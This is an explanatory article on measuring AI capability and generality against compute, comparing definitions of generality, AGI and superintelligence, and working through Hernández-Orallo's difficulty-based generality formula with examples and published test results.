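# Measuring how the capability and generality of AI systems grow with compute, and what the trends imply for superintelligence

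## What capability, generality, compute and superintelligence mean

An AI system can improve by solving harder problems, which is a gain in capability, or by solving more kinds of problems, which is a gain in generality. Most charts of AI progress show only capability, plotted against time or against compute, which is the amount of calculation used to build and run a system. People extend the lines on these charts to argue about when, or whether, AI will reach superintelligence, meaning that it exceeds humans at nearly every kind of mental work.

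The chess engine Stockfish is very capable but has almost no generality. Version 18, from 2026, plays better than any human even on old or cheap hardware, and gains up to 46 points over version 17 on Elo, the chess rating scale. It can't translate a sentence or add up a bill. An assistant on a home computer could instead be general but not very capable. It would set timers, sort receipts, translate menus and answer easy homework questions, getting nearly all of this right, but fail at anything that would take a person an hour's thought. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) discuss such an assistant in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* because it is less familiar than the savant who is brilliant at one thing. The term "general intelligence" is used for both breadth and brilliance, so there is no obvious name for a system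 that is broad but not very clever.

A system's capability is the difficulty of the tasks it can do. Its generality is how evenly it succeeds across all kinds of task up to a given difficulty. The definition of generality needs this limit because no system with finite resources can do everything, so without it no system would count as general.

*Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) describes a grid of squares in which a simulated agent must reach a goal square within a fixed number of steps. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable, because it handles every easy layout and no hard one. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist, perhaps because the goal was usually there during training. It can reach some distant goals but still miss one right beside it. An agent can therefore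 lack generality within a single test, not just across whole subjects.

High capability without matching generality also occurs in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, puzzles in which the solver continues or completes a sequence of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern and missed simple ones that followed another. These programs were small and purpose-built, so the result doesn't show how far capability and generality differ in large modern models.

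### Benchmarks, items and difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed a benchmark of 45 video games, with results for 23 AI systems and a human reference player. An item is a single question or task within a test. The same researchers gave 496 people a test of 23 items, each a lattice maze with yellow dots to collect.

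Difficulty is a number that the tester assigns to each item, and in the maze test it ranged from 8.88 to 19.41. The tester can base it on the item's own properties, such as the size of the maze, the density of the dots and the number of steps, or on how other test takers do, so that an item most of them solve counts as easy. Burden and Hernández-Orallo define difficulty in their grid as one minus the probability that an agent moving at random reaches the goal. If that agent reaches the goal in one run out of ten, the layout has difficulty 0.9.

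One reason to measure capability on a difficulty scale, rather than by the percentage of benchmark items a system gets right, is that the percentage depends on which items the benchmark's makers included. Adding a thousand impossible items to a test lowers every system's score towards zero, though no system has changed. A measure on the difficulty scale stays the same, because each system can still handle items up to the same difficulty.

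Another reason is that designers of human tests usually drop the very easy and very hard items, which don't help rank people because everyone passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues want to reconsider that practice. A specialist system fails some items that ought to be trivial, and a test without trivial items can't detect those failures.

### Compute and what multiplies it

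Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year over the last decade.

Inference compute is the computation a system uses each time someone runs it. For example, all the computation the chess engine Stockfish uses to examine positions, more than 500 million a second on the fastest hardware, is inference compute. Language models can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts and choosing among them. Because this can raise a model's score without changing the model, a capability score means little without knowing how much inference compute was used to get it.

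Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The training compute needed to match its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of about a factor of six each year for modern models across several benchmarks.

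Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and DeepMind's estimate is that effective compute grows by roughly one order of magnitude a year. The sum behind it is short:

- compute per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year
- spending on hardware grows by about 2.5 times a year
- algorithms improve by about 3 times a year

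The product of these factors is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10 and call conservative. The choice of the last factor matters more than the rounding, because using six instead of three doubles the product to 22.5. Over three years, growth of 10 times a year compounds to a factor of 1,000, and growth of 22.5 times a year compounds to more than 11,000.

Algorithmic efficiency is defined only relative to a level of performance on some task, unlike the other two factors in effective compute, which describe chips and money. Effective compute therefore already includes a measurement of capability, and that measurement depends on the task. A threefold efficiency gain on photographs may not be a threefold gain on legal reasoning or on planning a building site. Even a perfect figure for effective compute would measure only inputs. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities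 will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between if effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

### AGI and superintelligence

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes three levels of AI. Narrow AI performs one function at human level or better. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and perform nearly all the intellectual tasks that a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses humans in virtually all domains.

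"Human level" is an ambiguous standard. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) which humans are meant and at which of their capabilities. He defines AGI as a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. The DeepMind report uses a much lower standard, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It takes this standard from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which rates systems separately on depth (how well they perform) and breadth. AI could easily reach the two standards years apart, so any forecast of AGI needs to state which one it uses. The usual working definition, a system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks, is closer to DeepMind's.

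The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Wikipedia gives the chess program Fritz as an example of a system that doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain.

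Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts, not merely individuals, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, and perhaps work ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a cut-off a large enough group could always match a superintelligence by first building one. A system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no better, would fall between their AGI and their ASI, although most people might already consider it superintelligent.

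Bostrom and DeepMind therefore disagree about how capable a superintelligence must be, but both require it to outperform humans in virtually all domains. Genewein and colleagues conclude from this requirement that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not superintelligences, although each is superhuman in its own domain.

This is why we can't predict when superintelligence will arrive from a trend in capability alone. Stockfish could gain 46 Elo points a year for a century and come no closer to meeting either definition. Averages over many domains have the same problem, though less obviously. Suppose a test covers ten domains, all on a common scale with the same superhuman threshold, and a system passes the threshold in nine of them in year three and in the tenth in year twelve. If superintelligence requires passing in all ten, it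 arrives in year twelve. But the average may pass the threshold as early as year four, because scores far above it in nine domains make up for the low score in the tenth.

If T(d) is the date when a system clears the bar in domain d, then the date of superintelligence is the largest T(d), which is the date for the slowest domain. The average must clear the bar by then, because every domain is above it. Extrapolating the average therefore gives, at best, the earliest possible date for superintelligence. The word "virtually" weakens this argument somewhat by allowing a few domains to lag, but neither Bostrom's wording nor DeepMind's specifies how many.

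Current systems are uneven enough for the gap to matter. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which is more or less the home assistant. That description is now badly out of date. Genewein and colleagues list, among the feats of recent AI systems, translating a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language into another in under two weeks. Yet they judge that present models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to count as AGI, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Most charts leave out generality. They add that nobody has worked out how to measure general intelligence beyond the human level with a finite benchmark, so even the separate dates T(d) would be hard to establish.

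### The Cambridge project

Psychologists measured general intelligence in people for about a century without measuring how general any one person was. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general factor, *g*. Because *g* describes a group of test takers rather than an individual, it transfers badly to AI systems, which don't form a natural population. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the measure they published in 2021 was the first to separate an individual's generality from its capability.

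That measure followed from a grant. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute selected ten projects on artificial general intelligence to share $2 million donated by Elon Musk. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the question of what "general" means among the grant topics. The institute allotted $220,000 to the project that took up this question, "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". Its principal investigators were the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, according to CSER's page on the project.

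The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* (2023) treats generality as something to measure alongside performance. One of its questions is "How does generality relate to capability, to computational resources, and ultimately to risks?" Another is whether to define generality by tasks, goals or dominance, on which formal definitions still differ. A third is what safe trade-offs exist between a broad system of limited capability and a narrower, stronger one. CSER illustrates this contrast with a versatile home assistant and a machine translation system.

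Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that greater capability adds risk because a system can solve problems in ways its overseers don't anticipate, especially problems the overseers couldn't have solved themselves. A more general system takes longer to check because it does more things, but its users have a better idea of where it will fail. This is because, of two equally capable systems, the more general one succeeds more consistently on easy tasks and less often on hard ones. Their position paper argues from definitions and uses a grid world as an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than a measured relation between generality and accidents would be.

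The last research question on the grant page is the most relevant to forecasts: "Can we replace the monolithic notion of performance explosion with breadth growth?" In the familiar picture of a performance explosion, a single quantity called intelligence rises rapidly. Breadth growth would describe how many kinds of task a system can do, and at what level of difficulty, as time passes and compute increases.

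To build such a record, a measurer has to define generality, rate the difficulty of the items, and score each system separately for capability and generality. The measurer then puts many benchmarks on one scale, plots the results against time and compute, and tracks breadth alongside them. Any mistake in rating difficulty carries through to the final plot.

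## Choosing a definition of generality

Generality has at least four definitions, and the choice among them determines which of two systems counts as more general. It can mean a system's average success over many tasks, the number of tasks on which it meets a threshold, how efficiently it learns new skills, or how evenly it succeeds up to a given difficulty.

### Average success over many tasks

The most ambitious average covers every task that a computer could pose. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a chess game, a maze or a game of guessing how two coins will land. Legg and Hutter scale the rewards so that an agent can collect at most 1 in total from any environment.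 The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every such environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter chose these weights to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

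Legg and Hutter's measure distinguishes specialists from generalists well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward in one environment, but that environment has little weight, and Deep Blue earns low rewards elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation, would score higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. They could not calculate the scores because no program can compute K in general.

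The weighting also makes the score depend almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) points out, almost all environments are more complex than that. The measure was meant to be as broad as possible, but in practice it tests performance in simple environments, so a large improvement at complicated work would barely change the score.

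Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose a more practical average. They define a model's generality as its expected performance when someone draws tasks at random from a distribution Q:

generality(M) = E[f(M, t)], with t drawn from Q

where f(M, t) is the model's score on task t, between 0 and 1. The inputs are a distribution, a sample of tasks from it and a common scoring scale. Dhar and colleagues argue that this is all an evaluator needs. In particular, there is no need to assume that some fixed set of tasks captures ability, or that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the scores.

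Part of their evidence is that models rank differently on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. So a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other, but there could still be a general trait that both measure badly. The definition doesn't depend on whether such a trait exists.

### Why the budget belongs in the definition

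Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, adds a resource budget to the average:

generality(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Here μ is the distribution of tasks, and Π is agent A's performance on task τ within budget B. The budget limits compute, memory, practice episodes, time and calls to outside tools.

If a claim of generality doesn't specify a compute budget, its meaning changes as compute grows. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem of some kind on any attempt, and a program can check the answers. The model scores 20% with one attempt per problem and 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, with ten independent attempts. If the standard for generality is 80%, the same model fails with one attempt and passes with ten.

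The amount of compute that people consider normal rises over time. If compute per dollar improves 1.5 times a year, as in DeepMind's estimate of effective compute, the same money buys about 7.6 times as much after five years. The same software could then fail to count as general at first but qualify five years later. A chart that lets the compute budget rise mixes improvements in models with increases in computation. The ranking of two systems can also change with the budget, if one does better with a single attempt and the other gains more from a hundred. The remedy is to fix the compute budget or report performance at several budgets.

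Majumdar also offers a stricter version that replaces the average with a quantile, the highest score that the agent reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 90%, an agent that fails a fifth of the tasks gets a low score, however well it does on the rest.

### Breadth above a threshold

DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. This is the share of tasks with f(M, t) ≥ θ, where f(M, t) is system M's performance on task t and θ is the threshold. Using this definition requires a list of tasks, human results to set the threshold for each one, and a rule for how large the share must be.

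The framework is a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. The table shows its five levels of AI performance. The last column gives examples that Morris and colleagues assigned in September 2023, so it doesn't describe today's models.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
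| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results don't raise its rating. The system must also handle metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

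Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a test of generality should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but researchers measuring a trend then have to rerun old systems on the new tasks to know whether systems improved or the list became easier.

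The grid's two columns, narrow and general, are also a blunt measure of breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasts of an agent's impact need to know the degree. Above a zero level for systems with no ability, it sets out five grades:

1. one specific task, such as a single game
2. a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
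3. several domains that call on different cognitive abilities
4. the majority of human cognitive domains
5. all human cognitive tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo grade 1 for generality, Waymo's self-driving car grade 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools grade 3. They rate Claude higher on the complexity of the goals it can pursue, so the tie shows that they grade breadth separately from capability. Grade 3 is wide enough that a system could go from covering a few domains to covering almost half of all domains without changing grade. The scale therefore suits a policy document better than a chart of yearly progress.

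### Efficiency in learning new skills

Averages and thresholds both measure what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can give a system skill at any given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with some general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, because its skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers.

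Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Each task contributes, roughly,

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The measurer multiplies this by the value placed on the task and averages the product over a chosen scope of tasks. The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, weighting each by its probability.

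Priors are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Repeated examples don't add to a fast learner's experience, because it has already learned what they contain.

Generalization difficulty is how much the shortest program that succeeds in training would have to change to succeed in the test. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails on a test point at −0.1 labeled "true". A longer program, which stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one, gets the test point right.

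All three quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar priors, fixing the tasks and a level of skill that all of them can reach, and comparing how much experience each needs to get there.

The main formula also leaves out computation. It measures only how efficiently a system uses information, though Chollet mentions efficiency in compute, time and energy as possible additions. A system that learns from three examples by searching through billions of candidate programs would therefore score very well. The definition discounts skill that comes from more data, but discounting skill that comes from more compute would require another term.

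*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the g-index, a version that a computer can calculate. A system receives a task in English and writes a program by connecting ready-made blocks. The scoring method compares this program with a reference solution, and estimates generalization difficulty from how much the task differs from the nearest training tasks. The g-index only works for tasks whose solutions can be built from these blocks. A correct program can also score lower because it differs from the reference, although the restricted block language is meant to make this rare.

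### One set of scores, four rankings

The remaining definition is consistent success on tasks up to a given difficulty, which requires a difficulty rating for every task. Dhar and colleagues also use this definition, because two models may have the same average score even though one fails on trivial tasks and the other only on hard ones.

Here are three invented systems, Steady, Middling and Patchy, with their success rates on six tasks of increasing difficulty.

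| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Patchy | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average gives all tasks equal weight, and the threshold is 0.8. For learning efficiency, suppose that every task has the same value and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and that priors plus experience total 0.5 for Steady, 1.4 for Middling and 1.0 for Patchy. Middling's efficiency is then 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 1.4 = 0.25.

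We can roughly measure evenness by imagining each system's total score packed into the easiest tasks and adding up how far the system falls short on those tasks. Steady has no shortfall. Middling's total of 4.2 would fill the first four tasks, but it falls 0.3 short on each, for a total shortfall of 1.2. Patchy's shortfall is 2.1, mostly because it fails tasks 2 and 3.

| Definition | Steady | Middling | Patchy | Order, most general first |
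|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Middling, Patchy, Steady |
| Tasks at or above 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Patchy, Steady, Middling |
| Learning efficiency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Steady, Patchy, Middling |
| Success out of place (lower is better) | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Steady, Middling, Patchy |

The average suits someone who has a known mix of work and cares about the total amount done. Middling does the most work, though its user would have to check all of it. The threshold suits someone deciding which jobs to hand over without supervision, but its results depend heavily on where the bar is set. Lowering the bar from 0.8 to 0.7 takes Middling from passing no tasks to passing all six, and from last place to first.

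Learning efficiency suits researchers who are comparing training methods, or want to know how a system will cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for. It is a poor guide to what a finished product can do today. Evenness suits people who need to predict where a system will fail. It is also the best fit for asking whether breadth grows as fast as capability, because solving harder tasks doesn't raise the score any more than solving easier ones. For the same reason, it should be reported with a capability score. Steady, for example, ranks first on evenness but can't do any of the three hardest tasks.

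### The problem of choosing a task distribution

The example weighted all tasks equally, but each of the three systems is the most general under some weighting. Weights that halve with each step in difficulty give averages of 0.89 for Steady, 0.70 for Middling and 0.56 for Patchy. Legg and Hutter's sum would use these weights if each task's complexity in bits equalled its difficulty number. If only the three hardest tasks count, Patchy scores highest, with 0.9.

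Majumdar proves that if an agent does better on one task than on another, it can pass a test of generality under a task distribution concentrated on the first and fail the same test under one concentrated on the second. A claim of generality that must hold under every distribution is therefore a claim about the agent's worst task. Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. For example, if the definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks, the proof doesn't cover a shift of 1%.

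Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid an arbitrary choice of weights by basing them on complexity. But an environment's complexity, K, depends on which reference machine (roughly, which programming language) runs the programs. They anticipated this objection and answered that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. However, K is in the exponent of the weight, so a constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

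Hutter himself later helped show how serious this problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any fixed routine that a computer can follow and construct a machine that gives great weight to an environment where departing from the routine brings zero reward forever. With a suitable machine of this kind, the routine scores as close to the maximum as one likes, however stupid it is. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weights. It welcomes the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favouring the simple ones.

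One reply is that perverse reference machines don't matter if the measurer uses a natural one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) tested agents with a computable approximation of the measure on a simple reference machine. This produced a sensible ranking, which shows that the measure can work in practice, but the ranking was judged sensible because it matched what researchers already expected. Leike and Hutter say there is no answer in sight to which machine is the natural one.

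A better reply is to give up on neutrality and choose tasks that matter to people. Morris and colleagues want tasks that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Chollet makes the scope and the value of each task explicit inputs to his measure, and suggests giving no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience if the aim is to assess human-like intelligence. Majumdar's theorems allow this approach, since they rule out only claims that leave the distribution unstated. The approach also fits the question of superintelligence, which concerns domains that people care about. But it doesn't settle how to weight the domains, because the data can't determine whether law should count as one domain or ten.

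Sorting tasks by difficulty helps with part of the problem. Dhar and colleagues say that it gives quantities that stay stable when the task distribution shifts, which is true if the shift only changes the proportions of easy and hard tasks. But the success rate at each difficulty is still an average over whichever tasks someone chose at that difficulty. The same system could get very different results on moderately hard algebra problems and equally hard questions about contracts.

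If one system does at least as well as another on every task, no choice of weights will rank it lower. Newer models sometimes improve on older ones in this way, but an upgrade can also make a model worse at some tasks. To check whether the choice of weights determines the direction of a trend, a measurer can keep the tasks and the budget fixed from year to year, recalculate the trend under several weightings, and see whether it rises under some and falls under others.

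## Calculating capability and generality from task difficulty

Once every item has a difficulty rating, a tester can calculate a system's capability and generality from that system's results alone. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start from the agent characteristic curve, which plots the system's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h. To draw it, the tester groups items of similar difficulty, calculates the share of each group that the system solves, plots these shares, and joins the points.

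Sorting items by difficulty can change which system looks more general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two invented agents that each solve 15 of 24 items, split evenly across six tasks. The scattered agent solves some items in every task, while the orderly agent does well on the easy tasks and fails every item in the two hardest. The variance of the task scores is 0.016 for the scattered agent and 0.203 for the orderly one, so a tester who ignored difficulty would call the scattered agent more general. But the scattered agent fails every item in one of the four subject areas, even the easy items, so difficulty doesn't predict where it will fail.

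### The formulas

Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Capability has the same units as difficulty. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 6 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 6. Unlike an average score, capability doesn't change with the mix of easy and hard items, because equal intervals of difficulty get equal weight no matter how many items each contains.

Generality depends on where along the scale the successes fall. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first weight each success by its difficulty:

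M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when all the successes are at the easy end, and it then equals Ψ²/2. The spread, S, measures how far M exceeds this minimum, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

To see what S measures, suppose a system solves 60% of items at every difficulty from 0 to 10, so its capability is 6. To make its curve perfect up to 6 and zero afterwards, we would have to move 2.4 units of success from above 6 into the gaps below 6, over an average distance of 5 units of difficulty. The product of these two numbers is 12, which is half of S².

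When a system's curve is a step, there is nothing to move, so S is zero, 1/S is infinite, and the system is fully general. A fully general system that solves one item also solves every easier one, so one number, its capability, is enough to predict which items it will solve. If two systems are fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other does.

The table compares four systems, each with a capability of 6, on difficulties from 0 to 10. The last column is normalised generality, γ.

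| System | Success rate | M | S² | 1/S | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 up to 6, then 0 | 18 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Taper | 0.8 up to 5, then 0.4 | 25 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Flat | 0.6 throughout | 30 | 24 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reverse | 0 up to 4, then 1 | 42 | 48 | 0.14 | −1 |

The formulas for Ψ and S work on any curve with a finite area. The slope of the curve is a simpler measure, since a steeper fall means a more orderly system. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) makes this connection but notes that slope alone can't separate an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 from one that is perfect up to 2. Real curves are also jagged, especially for computer programs, so they often have no single slope. For a smooth curve that falls like a cumulative normal distribution, S equals the standard deviation. A system with a capability of 6 and a spread of 1 would then solve about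 84% of items at difficulty 5 and 16% at difficulty 7.

### Putting generality on a scale from −1 to +1

Spread is measured in units of difficulty, so a spread of 2 on mazes isn't comparable with a spread of 2 on letter puzzles. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore normalise spread against reference curves, aiming for a generality γ of 1 for a step curve, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for the least general curve, which has all its successes at the hard end. On a test whose difficulty runs from 0 to q, S² is Ψ(q − Ψ) for the flat curve and twice that for the least general one.

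The formula printed in their paper doesn't achieve this. It takes the square root of

(S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)) / Ψ(q − Ψ)

and reverses the sign. For any system more general than a flat curve, this quantity is negative and has no real square root. Leaving out the root solves the problem:

γ = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ))

For Taper this is 1 − 14/24, or about 0.42. Another possible repair takes the square root of the absolute value and then restores the sign, which would give Taper about 0.65. Both repairs rank systems in the same order but produce different averages and correlations, so anyone comparing new results with the published ones needs to check which version the researchers' code uses.

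Normalised generality also depends on the test's range of difficulty. Suppose a tester adds impossible items to Taper's test, so that it runs from 0 to 20. Taper's capability and spread stay the same, but its γ rises from 0.42 to 0.83. A chart of γ over several years would therefore need a fixed range of difficulty. Otherwise, γ could rise only because the range had widened.

A flat curve can have two different causes. A specialist might solve every item in 60% of subject areas and none in the rest, while an unreliable generalist might have a 60% chance of solving any item on each attempt. Both would get the same Ψ and γ. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) separates them by counting an item as solved only if the agent is expected to succeed on it at least, say, 70% of the time. The specialist then still scores 60%, and the unreliable generalist drops to zero. Applying this threshold requires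 running each item many times.

### Tests on people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to 13 combinations of test and difficulty measure. The last column shows the correlation between capability and normalised generality across the people, animals or systems that took the test.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean γ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
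| Mazes | people | features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | people and programs | complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | people, macaques, neural networks | distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | rats | number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Iris flowers | classifiers | neighbouring flowers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers | classifiers | depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |
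| Chess, 2005 | programs | opponents' scores | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Chess, 2015 | programs | opponents' scores | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Atari games | AI systems and a human | comparison with the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games | AI systems and a human | ranks among players | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| General video games | AI systems | ranks among players | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | orangutans | ranks among animals | 0.74 | 0.13 |
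| Primate test battery | people, chimpanzees, orangutans | a reference distribution | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The figures for the 2015 chess championship look like a copying error. Both are identical to the figures for the letter series, and according to the caption of the paper's chess plots, average generality was higher in 2015 than in 2005.

According to Hernández-Orallo's notes to the published code, 530 people took the maze test, and the results cover the 496 who supplied demographic details. About 13% of the 496 had a γ below zero, meaning their successes leaned towards the harder mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people used strategies that suit only some layouts, such as always grabbing the nearest dot or staying near the middle. Some of them may have been unlucky, since 23 right-or-wrong answers per person are few for estimating a whole curve. The researchers also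 ran a factor analysis, a method for finding hidden traits behind a group's scores, and no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Some individuals were still very general, which a factor analysis of the group can't reveal.

The letter series test had 35 puzzles. The researchers calculated each puzzle's difficulty from its pattern, without using people's results. The 48 people had a mean γ of 0.45, so puzzles with more complex patterns tended to be harder for them. More capable people also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.08 to 0.58. The 12 programs varied more. Those that gave the same letter for every puzzle had low generality, except the one that always answered "a", because "a" happened to be right for a few easy puzzles. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs from examples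 and was not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human group in both capability and generality.

For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused data from an experiment on people, macaques and six neural networks. Participants saw a distorted picture of an object for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two clear pictures matched it. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.92, by far the highest in the table, but they distrust it. The images covered only a small range of difficulty, so a very capable group's curve falls steeply near the end of the range, which alone produces a high generality score. Each result was also an average over a group, and the groups ranged from 1,472 people to five monkeys. With only eight data points in all, the experiment is weak evidence about whether capability and generality are correlated.

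In this experiment, people and macaques always got more than 60% of the easiest images right, where guessing would give 50%. None of the neural networks consistently scored above 60% on these images.

A single capacity figure poorly described what rats could do in the odour span task, because their success did not drop sharply at any limit. In this task, a rat must pick out a new smell from those it has already met. Researchers often record how many correct choices it makes in a row, which treats memory as having a fixed capacity, with perfect performance below it and failure above. The curves for ten rats, tested with up to 72 odours, were close to flat. Success declined slightly well before any supposed limit and continued well after it.

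The classifiers are programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species from four measurements of their petals and sepals. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took 473 of them from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results, and removed those with an accuracy below 0.35, about what guessing would achieve. They tried two measures of difficulty with the remaining 419 classifiers and got a positive correlation with one and a negative correlation with the other.

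### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

If generality fell as capability rose, AI systems would become more specialised as they improved. Spearman found a similar pattern in people. He divided them into a group with normal ability and a group with low ability, and calculated how strongly each group's scores on different tests were correlated. The average correlation was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal group. This suggested that general intelligence matters less among more able people, a pattern psychologists named Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

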